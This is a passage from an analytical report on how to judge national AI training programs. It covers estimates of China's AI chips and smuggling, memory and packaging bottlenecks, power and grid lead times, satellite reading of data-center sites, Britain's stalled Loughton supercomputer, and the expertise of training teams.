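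This last assumption largely determines the answer. ChinaTalk considers it plausible that anywhere from 10 to 30 percent of the chips are in use, which implies a total of 5.6 million chips at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end. Nearly all of those totals fall within the range of the supply-side estimate, so the two methods would probably have seemed to agree even if one was badly wrong.

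The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 20 percent is meant to be the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 H100e already include chips that are idle at night and training clusters that are unused for eight months a year. The number actually running is lower, at 237,000 for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year). Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. Black-market buyers in China pay one and a half to two times the normal price, which makes it hard to defend the published figure by saying that four-fifths of the country's chips are surplus to its present workloads, for example because they are new and not yet installed.

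The two totals also cover different chips. The supply side includes a million rented H100e, while the demand side divides by the chips China has purchased. The published demand figure is more than 50 percent too high when compared with the 1.8 million H100e inside the country, so the match at 2.8 million is only weak confirmation. The workload method is more useful for setting a minimum, because China's services couldn't run on much less than a few hundred thousand H100e.

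China's official total is a somewhat better check. The National Data Administration's annual Digital China Development Report put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) at the end of 2025, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026). The report gives this speed for 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs 0.989 petaflops, so the total is about 1.6 million H100e. An analyst who mistook it for an 8-bit speed would get only 800,000.

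The official number is within about 15 percent of ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e in China. The agency presumably relies on reports from data center operators, which would make its number independent of ChinaTalk's guesses. But it may leave out smuggled and military chips, and may include older processors that ChinaTalk ignored, so errors may cancel out here too. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a newer figure from the industry ministry, for the end of March 2026. If it also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.9 million H100e, an increase of 18 percent in three months.

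### Estimating what smugglers bring in

One court case raised ChinaTalk's median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (here 200,000) to show how likely different totals are. After the first version, American prosecutors charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed servers on to China. ChinaTalk raised its lower bound for smuggling in response.

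This 30 percent increase reflects new information about chips that had already moved. A simulation that allows for undetected smuggling should include schemes like this one, so the first version probably allowed for too little smuggling. The evidence is also less definite than the headline sum suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, though it also alleges that most of the servers went there.

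For 2024, ChinaTalk used the CNAS (2025) median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips and treated each chip as one H100. Epoch AI calculates that about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were slower A100s, which lowers the total to 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Epoch AI's own study gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points.

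On the supply side, the researchers listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Almost 90 percent of this comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centers. The researchers then assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, partly because detection rates are about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give 1.1 million, but their median estimate is 530,000 because they allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, especially in the Megaspeed case.

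At the other end, they multiplied the number of vendors on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sells. Following CNAS, they assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They allowed for larger volumes between April and July 2025, when the ban on H20s increased demand, and added a share for buyers who bypass the vendors. Their median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

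The final estimate averages random draws from the two distributions. This raises the median, because both have long upper tails, and it narrows the interval. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either method's own (180,000 and 230,000). That would be justified if the two methods were independent, but they share some cases, and the assumed detection rate is mostly a guess. A cautious analyst would keep the wider interval. The choice between the medians matters less, because using Epoch AI's instead of ChinaTalk's raises the supply-side total for China only from 2.8 to about 3 million H100e.

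Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree mostly about which chips the smugglers carried. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips, 30 percent more than ChinaTalk's 216,000. The gap grows to more than 50 percent in H100e because Epoch AI believes that about half of the chips were from Nvidia's much faster Blackwell generation.

As a separate check, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because an exporter in Malaysia has reason to hide the destination, while an importer in China, where selling these chips is legal, has less to hide. At the prices in the Supermicro case and in press reports on the black market, the $3.2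 billion difference would buy about 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, around a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going, so a server that travels from Malaysia through Hong Kong can appear in only one of the two records. Some of the servers may also not contain AI chips. The comparison supports the view that smuggling is substantial, but it can't show whether the total is 300,000 or a million. C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found evidence of diversion in six months of government records and in trade data. It describes its tally as almost certainly too low.

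### What limits future supply

A program that starts in a year or two will mostly use chips that don't exist yet. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than ChinaTalk counted in China. To forecast how many chips a country can get, an analyst has to find the slowest step in producing them.

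An AI chip combines one or more processor dies with several stacks of HBM in a single package. A shortage of any part stops production, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* warns that chip counts alone don't show which part is short. Packaging adds losses of its own. If a package has ten parts and the factory attaches each one successfully 98 percent of the time, only 82 percent of the packages will work, and a failed package can waste good processors and memory along with it. The number of finished chips that a stock of memory allows is therefore:

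chips = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

For example, according to Epoch AI's report on Huawei, updated in September 2026, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, but with a packaging yield of 80 percent, each working chip uses ten. Huawei's production through 2025 would have consumed about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more chips. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because smuggled memory covered some of the production in 2025.

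Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to the same report's median estimate. That total includes the 430,000 910Cs and 750,000 of a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower but more plentiful memory. The other 320,000 are 950DTs, a version of the 950 with HBM, and 240,000 of them use HBM made in China. Together, the 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100e. The chips with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 H100e.

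Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei's output could fall in 2027 before Chinese memory makers catch up. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even that estimate relies on a forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will increase the silicon wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. But it leaves out chips made with smuggled HBM or slower memory, which together make up a large part of Huawei's production today.

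Earlier forecasts got the direction right but not always the quantities. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted HBM would become Huawei's bottleneck. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, a number it called very aggressive and double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now believes Huawei did make that many. But CFR's conclusion that Huawei's output would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and a smaller percentage after that, still agrees with the newer estimate because Nvidia has grown so quickly.

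Processor output may later become the limit again. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so they make larger dies to compensate, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that produces working phone processors 70 percent of the time would succeed only 12 percent of the time with a die six times as large. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the memory shortage will ease and each chip's weakness will matter more.

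Export licenses can change a country's chip supply faster than factories can. ChinaTalk's count excludes pending Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 in arithmetic, because regulators had not decided whether to allow the sales. If Washington and Beijing both approved a million H200s, China would gain more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026. Either government can block sales. After Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that with no exports or smuggling in 2026, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China, and that approving one Blackwell chip, the B30A, would shrink this advantage dramatically. A forecast for China should therefore have a separate version for each licensing decision, because an average would not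 match any expected outcome.

Countries that buy from Nvidia with American approval, such as Korea, still have to wait for the same parts. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia is considering putting less memory in its next flagship chip, the Rubin Ultra, because HBM is scarce. It also notes that the densest systems built around the chip have reportedly been delayed to 2028. Korea's memory makers may give it some influence over deliveries, but Nvidia still decides who gets the finished chips.

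### What an H100e figure leaves out

H100e measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies and count as about half an H100 each, but the 950DT moves data to and from its memory two and a half times as fast. That makes it much better at generating text, where the chip has to read the model's parameters again and again. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. Measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, Huawei's projected output in 2028 would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's rather than 1 percent.

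Software determines how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Developers can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost if they have to. An analyst can allow for the weaker software by assuming lower utilization, but few Ascend runs have been published, so it is hard to judge how much lower.

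Chips also break, and ChinaTalk's total does not subtract those that have burned out. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, so their owners have to find other engineers and spare parts. Breakdowns matter most in a large training run, where one failed chip can interrupt thousands of others.

Finally, an H100e total doesn't show whether the chips can work together. An H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower connections. Some black-market vendors sell a few dozen chips a month, enough for a university laboratory but not for a large cluster. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, however, involved tens of thousands of chips each. Huawei connects more chips in one system than Nvidia does, with 384 today and up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026. In the larger system, though, data between distant chips must share congested links. The National Data Administration counts 42 Chinese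 clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 80,000 H100e if the comparison uses Colossus 2's capacity in June 2026.

By these distinctions, about 670,000 of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e, less than a quarter, would suit a large national training run. Excluding the rented chips leaves 1.8 million, and excluding the Chinese-made chips, which are harder to train on, leaves about 910,000. Another 245,000 are H20s and a similar AMD chip, which are better suited to serving users. Smugglers brought in two-thirds of the remaining 670,000. Given the range of smuggling estimates, the usable total could be anywhere from 410,000 to 1.6 million.

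Many of those chips are already in use, but a program might not need all of them. A 100-day run on 100,000 H100s, at 40 percent utilization and 8-bit precision, would use more compute than the estimate for Grok 4 and about half of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. China very probably has enough chips for a run of that size, if the program can take them from their current users and gather them at one site.

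## Checking power, sites and construction time

A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 153 megawatts at full load. China generates thousands of times that much electricity, and most other countries that announce a training program generate many times that much. National electricity output is therefore a poor test of feasibility, because almost every program passes it.

A site can struggle to get power even if it would use only a small share of a country's electricity. According to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), Britain's data centers have a capacity of about 2 gigawatts and use around 2.5 percent of the country's electricity. At that ratio, a 90-megawatt site would use about 0.1 percent. Yet the developer of a 90-megawatt site on the edge of London has learned that the grid can't supply it until the 2030s. A training program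 needs firm power, which a supplier has committed to deliver at any hour, at a particular site by a particular date.

Regional totals can mislead in the same way. The British government asked developers who wanted to join its AI Growth Zones, areas with faster grid connections, to show access to at least 500 megawatts by 2030. By September 2025 the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, had written one letter supporting an application, for a former steelworks at Ravenscraig in Scotland. The extract that NESO (2025) released lists six connection agreements that total 1,600 megawatts, more than three times the minimum. But the agreements are at six different substations, none is for more than 300 megawatts, and one does not start until 2033. The developer had obtained most of them for battery storage and was still trying to change them to cover data centers.

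### What has to arrive, and how long it takes

The grid connection often takes longest. The developer applies for a certain number of megawatts, and the grid operator studies whether its lines can carry the load. If they can't, it has to reinforce them first. Five of the six agreements in NESO's letter have reference numbers that appear to date them to 2023, and their power is due five to seven years later, between 2028 and 2030. The sixth appears to date from 2025, with power due eight years later.

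Power reaches a large site at high voltage, so the site needs a substation with transformers to lower it. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which large transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and the largest took 144. That is two and a half to nearly three years, less than the four years in the title.

A developer can avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but demand for turbines is high. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) cites Wood Mackenzie figures of 110 gigawatts of turbines on order at the end of 2025, manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts, and lead times of six years. If the capacity is annual, the orders amount to less than two years of production, so the six years probably apply to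 the largest turbines or to buyers without a reserved place in the queue. The wait may also shorten. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production and that Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market.

Turbines alone may not be enough, because the power demand of AI computers changes abruptly. Thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, and the load can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Sites therefore add batteries to absorb the swings. The IEA has also tracked on-site gas projects by satellite, and many are still at an early stage, according to its article *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The same article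 reports 45 gigawatts of agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors. Those agreements are conditional, so an analyst shouldn't count them toward a program due this decade.

Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so the site needs chillers or cooling towers. It also needs diesel generators in case the main supply fails. This equipment can take a year or more to arrive, but builders can usually order it while they put up the building. A conventional data center takes 24 to 36 months to build, while prefabricated modules can arrive within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. For the very large sites that Epoch AI tracks, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over one year to about 3.6 years.

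Because these waits overlap, the longest one determines the date. Suppose a program picks a site and orders everything in December 2026. The building could be ready by December 2028, but the transformers would arrive around the middle of 2029. After a few months of installation and testing and a 100-day training run, the model would be finished around the end of 2029. If the site needed new turbines with a six-year wait, the model would be finished in 2033. Developers who know about these waits order equipment early. Chevron bought seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. An analyst should therefore ask whether a program, or a company it can work with, already has the equipment on order.

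### Reading a site from outside

An outsider can often estimate a site's power without the owner's help. The best-documented public effort is Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers hub, an open database of the largest AI sites. Epoch AI generally treats buildings as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart and share an owner or operator. Its *Methodology* explains how the researchers find and measure each site.

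Analysts start from news, company statements and permits, then look for the site in satellite images. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse but frequent, so they show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better show the equipment. An AI data center can look like a warehouse, but it has cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby.

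The cooling equipment also reveals the site's size, because it has to remove about as much heat as the computers produce. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, the researchers worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the power of the whole site. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, a count of seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

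Permits and filings provide a second estimate. American sites normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, which shows their number and size. Backup generators often cover a site's full load, though at the biggest sites they increasingly don't. Permits for gas turbines may include blueprints and the number of buildings. Grid operators also publish figures on new demand, as MISO, which covers much of the central United States, did in 2024. In Britain, *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction*, in which a developer asks the national government to decide on its project, describes an on-site power plant of about 270 to 350 megawatts. Such a document shows what the developer wants to build, but the analyst still has to check whether the developer has the turbines.

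Epoch AI's six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave figures of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The full campus of eight buildings therefore needs about 1.2 gigawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.4, about 840 megawatts of that goes to the computers. Epoch AI assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, including $26 billion for servers and networks, so the campus would cost about $32 billion. The developer, Crusoe, began construction in 2024 and aimed to finish in two years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, satellite images suggest that the first two buildings were running by late September 2025.

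The same method can estimate the number of chips. Two buildings provide about 210 megawatts for computers. A GB200 chip uses about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so the buildings can power about 100,000 chips. That fits the number that trained GPT-6 Astra there, but this isn't a fully independent test because Epoch AI's sources for the site include a Crusoe report that gave the number of chips.

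Based on product specifications, the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. In practice, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values, and Epoch AI believes any one estimate of computer power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, that range is roughly 210 to 420 megawatts. The researchers had tuned the model on some of the same reference values, so errors at an unfamiliar site could be larger. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers, the model's estimate for one building was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

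Even a correct power figure leaves the amount of compute uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that 237 megawatts of electricity for computers at the Omaha site support 199,000 H100 equivalents. The first two buildings at Abilene had about 250,000 on less power because their chips were newer.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It covers American sites best and misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious external cooling. Some sites also mix several kinds of building. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which includes weatherproof tents and rented space, Epoch AI had to combine land maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for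 Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, so another team might read them differently.

These gaps matter more for national programs than for American companies. If each Vera Rubin chip draws about 2 kilowatts, Korea's 10,000 chips need a site of around 50 megawatts. A site that small could escape notice if the government had not announced it. In countries that do not publish permits, the analyst has to rely mostly on images, which show little until construction begins.

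### A ladder of evidence

Before construction begins, an analyst can still check how far a project has got. The table ranks the usual stages by how strongly they support a claim that the site will open. Projects don't always go through them in this order.

| Stage | What shows it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Speech or press release | Almost everything, including the choice of site |
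| Financed | Budget line, signed loan or customer contract | Later votes, missed milestones, a customer's exit |
| Permitted | Planning and air permits for the current design | A redesign may need new permits |
| Grid connection agreed | Signed agreement with megawatts and a date | The grid operator may postpone the date |
| Under construction | Cleared land, foundations and roofs in satellite images | Builders may pause, and equipment may arrive late |
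| Powered | Live substation or working turbines | The chips may not have arrived |
| Running | Active cooling in thermal images, reports from users | The chips may be serving other customers |

Figures on how many projects move from one stage to the next are scarce, but British figures suggest that few projects with a grid agreement will open soon. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the demand in contracted connection offers rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts, and data centers accounted for at least 80 gigawatts, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The government thinks Britain will need about 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030, which is 4 more than it has. Even if Britain builds all 4, they will equal only 5 percent of the 80 gigawatts. Some of the rest will open later, but Ofgem, the energy regulator, regards part of the queue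 as speculative.

Ofgem has proposed a fee that would make a place in the grid connection queue better evidence that a developer intends to build. Slaughter and May's *Ofgem's plan to cull the data centre connection queue* explains that data centers of 40 megawatts or more would have to put up between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt and keep it in place until they receive power. For a 90-megawatt site, the total would be between £21 million and £64 million, which the developer would lose if it abandoned the project.

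Delays are common even among more advanced projects. Sifted cites data from the research firm Sightline Climate suggesting that 26 percent of data center capacity was delayed in 2025. The IEA had earlier warned that grid strain could delay up to a fifth of projects, according to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*. Neither percentage measures the length of the delays. Despite the surge in spending, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its forecast of data center demand in 2030 close to the one from 2025 because of shortages in energy and technology supply chains.

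Epoch AI's construction times, which range from one to 3.6 years, need care for a similar reason. Its database includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. Applying that range to a newly announced project would make the project look faster and more likely to be completed than it is. Stargate UK, for example, was to start with 8,000 chips in 2026, but OpenAI halted it over energy costs and regulation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*.

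### Britain's largest planned AI supercomputer

The 90-megawatt site on the edge of London, in Loughton, Essex, belongs to Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centers. In January 2025, Nscale said the site was "equipped with 50MW" and could grow to 90MW, according to Computer Weekly. That September, Microsoft announced that it would build the country's largest supercomputer with Nscale. It would have 23,040 chips, according to Tomás's *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners*. A year later, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the site might not have enough power for years. In October, Microsoft withdrew. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) notes that Reuters gave no reason, so the lack of power is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

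The public record contained some earlier warnings. *Plans For a Three-story Data Facility in Loughton, Northeast London* (Oladimeji, 2023) reported that the site's previous owner, a scaffolding company, had applied for planning permission in 2023 and that the application did not mention power capacity. Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* reported that the site was still a scaffolding yard in 2026. Nscale had also made the planned building 50 percent taller, and the town council's planning officers wanted a completely new application. Nscale moved the opening to 2027 but attributed the delay to newer chips.

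The original plan was to use 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips, which draw about 1.4 kilowatts each. With servers, networks and a peak PUE of 1.4, they would need about 79 megawatts, so the 50 megawatts Nscale mentioned in January 2025 could not have supported the supercomputer. Nscale then switched to Vera Rubin chips, which draw about 2 kilowatts each. The same number of these would need roughly 112 megawatts, more than the site's planned maximum.

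The document to ask for at the announcement was the grid connection agreement, including its megawatts, its date and the grid works on which that date depended. The British government required applicants for AI Growth Zones to provide a letter confirming a secured agreement or allocated capacity, unless they had a credible plan for on-site power. Such a letter might not have been enough for Loughton. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reports that the site had planning permission and a 90-megawatt connection, and Ingham reports that the supply was due by the end of 2026. But Nscale blames a "London-wide grid issue", and the Greater London Authority describes energy as the most critical constraint on data centers in the capital. If the agreement depended on upgrades to London's grid, an analyst could have asked how far those upgrades had got.

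Nscale is now looking for other sources of power, reportedly including fuel cells. A new government policy from October 2026 may help some similar projects by letting data centers that the government considers "exceptionally strategic" run on-site generators while they wait for a grid connection. A national training program would have a good chance of qualifying, but it would still need to obtain the generators.

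### Do larger clusters take longer to build?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying its model. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. At around $3 billion the developer usually needs a new data center, which takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion it may also need a power plant, which takes two to three years. A $300 billion cluster would require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

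Longer construction times also delay decisions about the next cluster, because investors prefer to see what one cluster earns before they pay for a much larger one. OpenAI's computing hardware was worth about $15 billion and growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, so on that trend it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI estimated that it would reach that value in 2035.

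A government doesn't need to wait for profits, so the investment part of this argument applies less to national programs. The physical delays apply just as much, though some builders have shortened them. xAI completed the first Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 1.1 million H100e in sixteen months, while Epoch AI's figures would suggest at least two to three years for a site of that cost. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI's lead time runs from planning to a deployed model, while the sixteen months cover only construction.

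The fast builds are also hard to copy. xAI put the first Colossus in an empty factory and used mobile gas turbines until the grid could supply it, so it skipped two of the longest waits. A program that starts now would face a much longer queue for turbines, unless its government could take over another buyer's turbines. Other large projects fit Epoch AI's argument better. Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years. Two years therefore seems a reasonable central assumption for building a gigawatt site, and sixteen months is plausible only if the program already has the chips and either the turbines or the grid connection. A site of 50 or 100 megawatts can be quicker to build, but its grid connection may not be any quicker, as Loughton shows.

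### Training one model at several sites

If no single site can get enough power in time, a program can use several. In the simplest form of distributed training, every site has a full copy of the model. Each site runs different text through its copy and calculates how the parameters should change. The sites then exchange these changes, average them and apply the average, so all the copies stay identical.

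How much splitting a run between sites slows training depends mostly on the network. Suppose two sites with 50,000 H100s each train a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one step on 50 million tokens takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The two sites together can do this in 7.6 seconds at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision. Each site then has to send 16 bits per parameter, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 trillion bits per second does this in 1.6 seconds, which would make the run about a fifth longer if the chips sat idle while they waited. Developers can avoid much of this loss by sending the first results while the chips work on the rest. On a link a tenth as fast, the exchange would take 16 seconds, and the run would take about three times as long if the chips waited for it. Distance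 matters much less, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

Sites with slow links can exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies are combined. With 500 steps between exchanges, even the slow link would add only 16 seconds to about an hour of training. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of compute. Early tests used models far smaller than those at the frontier, so this loss of efficiency is hard to predict for a large national program. A site with older chips or frequent breakdowns can also delay the others, unless the developer gives it less work.

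Distributed training divides the demand for power among sites but does not reduce it. The 100,000 H100s that need 153 megawatts at one site could run at three sites with 51 megawatts each, but the program would then need three buildings, three grid connections and links between them. Splitting the run helps if spare power is scattered around the country, but not if the same overloaded grid delays all three sites. Epoch AI's outline of a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites averages about 435 megawatts per site, less than half the power of the Abilene campus. RAND has studied whether Europe could pool its much smaller clusters in the same way.

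## Checking people, know-how and money

By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and five AI labs accounted for 25 of them, according to *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface. Few people have managed a training run of that size, so a government can have its chips, power and site in place and still lack a team that can use them.

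### What a training team has to know

A team can usually afford only one full-size run, so it chooses the model's design from small experiments and has to judge which results will still hold at a hundred times the size. If the model's prediction error suddenly jumps during the run, someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or skip some of the training text, while thousands of expensive chips do nothing useful.

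Keeping the cluster running is a separate job. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 loses five or six a day, and a cluster of 100,000 loses one about every 26 minutes. The team needs software that detects each failure, swaps in a spare chip and resumes training from a recent saved copy of the model.

Other specialists prepare the data, and good preparation can make up for a lot of computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by pruning, deduplicating and selecting their data. Post-training requires people who can invent tasks for the model, write programs to score its answers, and notice when it has found a way to score well without doing the task.

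These skills are also hard to keep. *EU AI* (Stasenko and Langlais, 2026) describes training as continuous work, in which each model helps prepare data, build practice environments and check answers for the next one. Stasenko and Langlais, who help run Pleias, an independent European AI lab, believe a team's know-how starts to decay as soon as it stops training models.

### Why head counts mislead

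Counts of graduates and papers mostly measure people other than those needed to train a large model. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the AI Index, while universities on their own produced one. An engineer who has kept 10,000 chips working for three months may never have published a paper.

The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* reports the Index's count of people who write AI papers or file AI patents. The leading country, evidently the United States, has 220,520, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. South Korea is not in the top three, yet it produced five notable models in 2025, while Europe produced two, one British and one French. China isn't in the top three either, although it publishes more AI papers than any other country, so the count presumably misses most Chinese researchers.

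Some figures also include people a program can't employ. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a group of mid-sized economies. A Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years would count toward the 87, but would help a Canadian program only by moving back.

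### Better indicators

The most useful indicator is probably the size of the last model the same team trained. Korea's A.X K1, with 33 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 150 times as much, in 100 days at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, so an increase of that size takes about three years. If the A.X K1 team won the new project, it would need at least one run of intermediate size, and the schedule should include time for it.

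The same figures show how well the team ran its cluster. The chips that trained A.X K1 would have performed 6.4 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP over the 73 days at peak 16-bit speed. The run used 21 to 31 percent of that, a utilization that is a little low for a large run but suggests a competent team.

Developers' technical reports list the people who did the work, and an analyst can check how many names recur from one model to the next. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, updated its study of DeepSeek to cover 356 researchers on seven papers. Thirty-one of them appear on all seven, so DeepSeek has kept its most experienced staff together through several generations of models.

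Of the 271 researchers whose careers the study could trace, 145 (53.5 percent) had only been affiliated with institutions in China. The Hoover researchers conclude that China now trains frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. But only ten of the 31 core team members are known to have had exclusively Chinese affiliations. The other 21 either worked or studied abroad or have careers the study could not trace, so foreign experience may matter more among core members than the overall figure suggests.

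The study also found that the core members' median citation count rose from about 700 to 1,200 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's recent work. Citation counts are therefore more useful for confirming a team's success than for predicting it.

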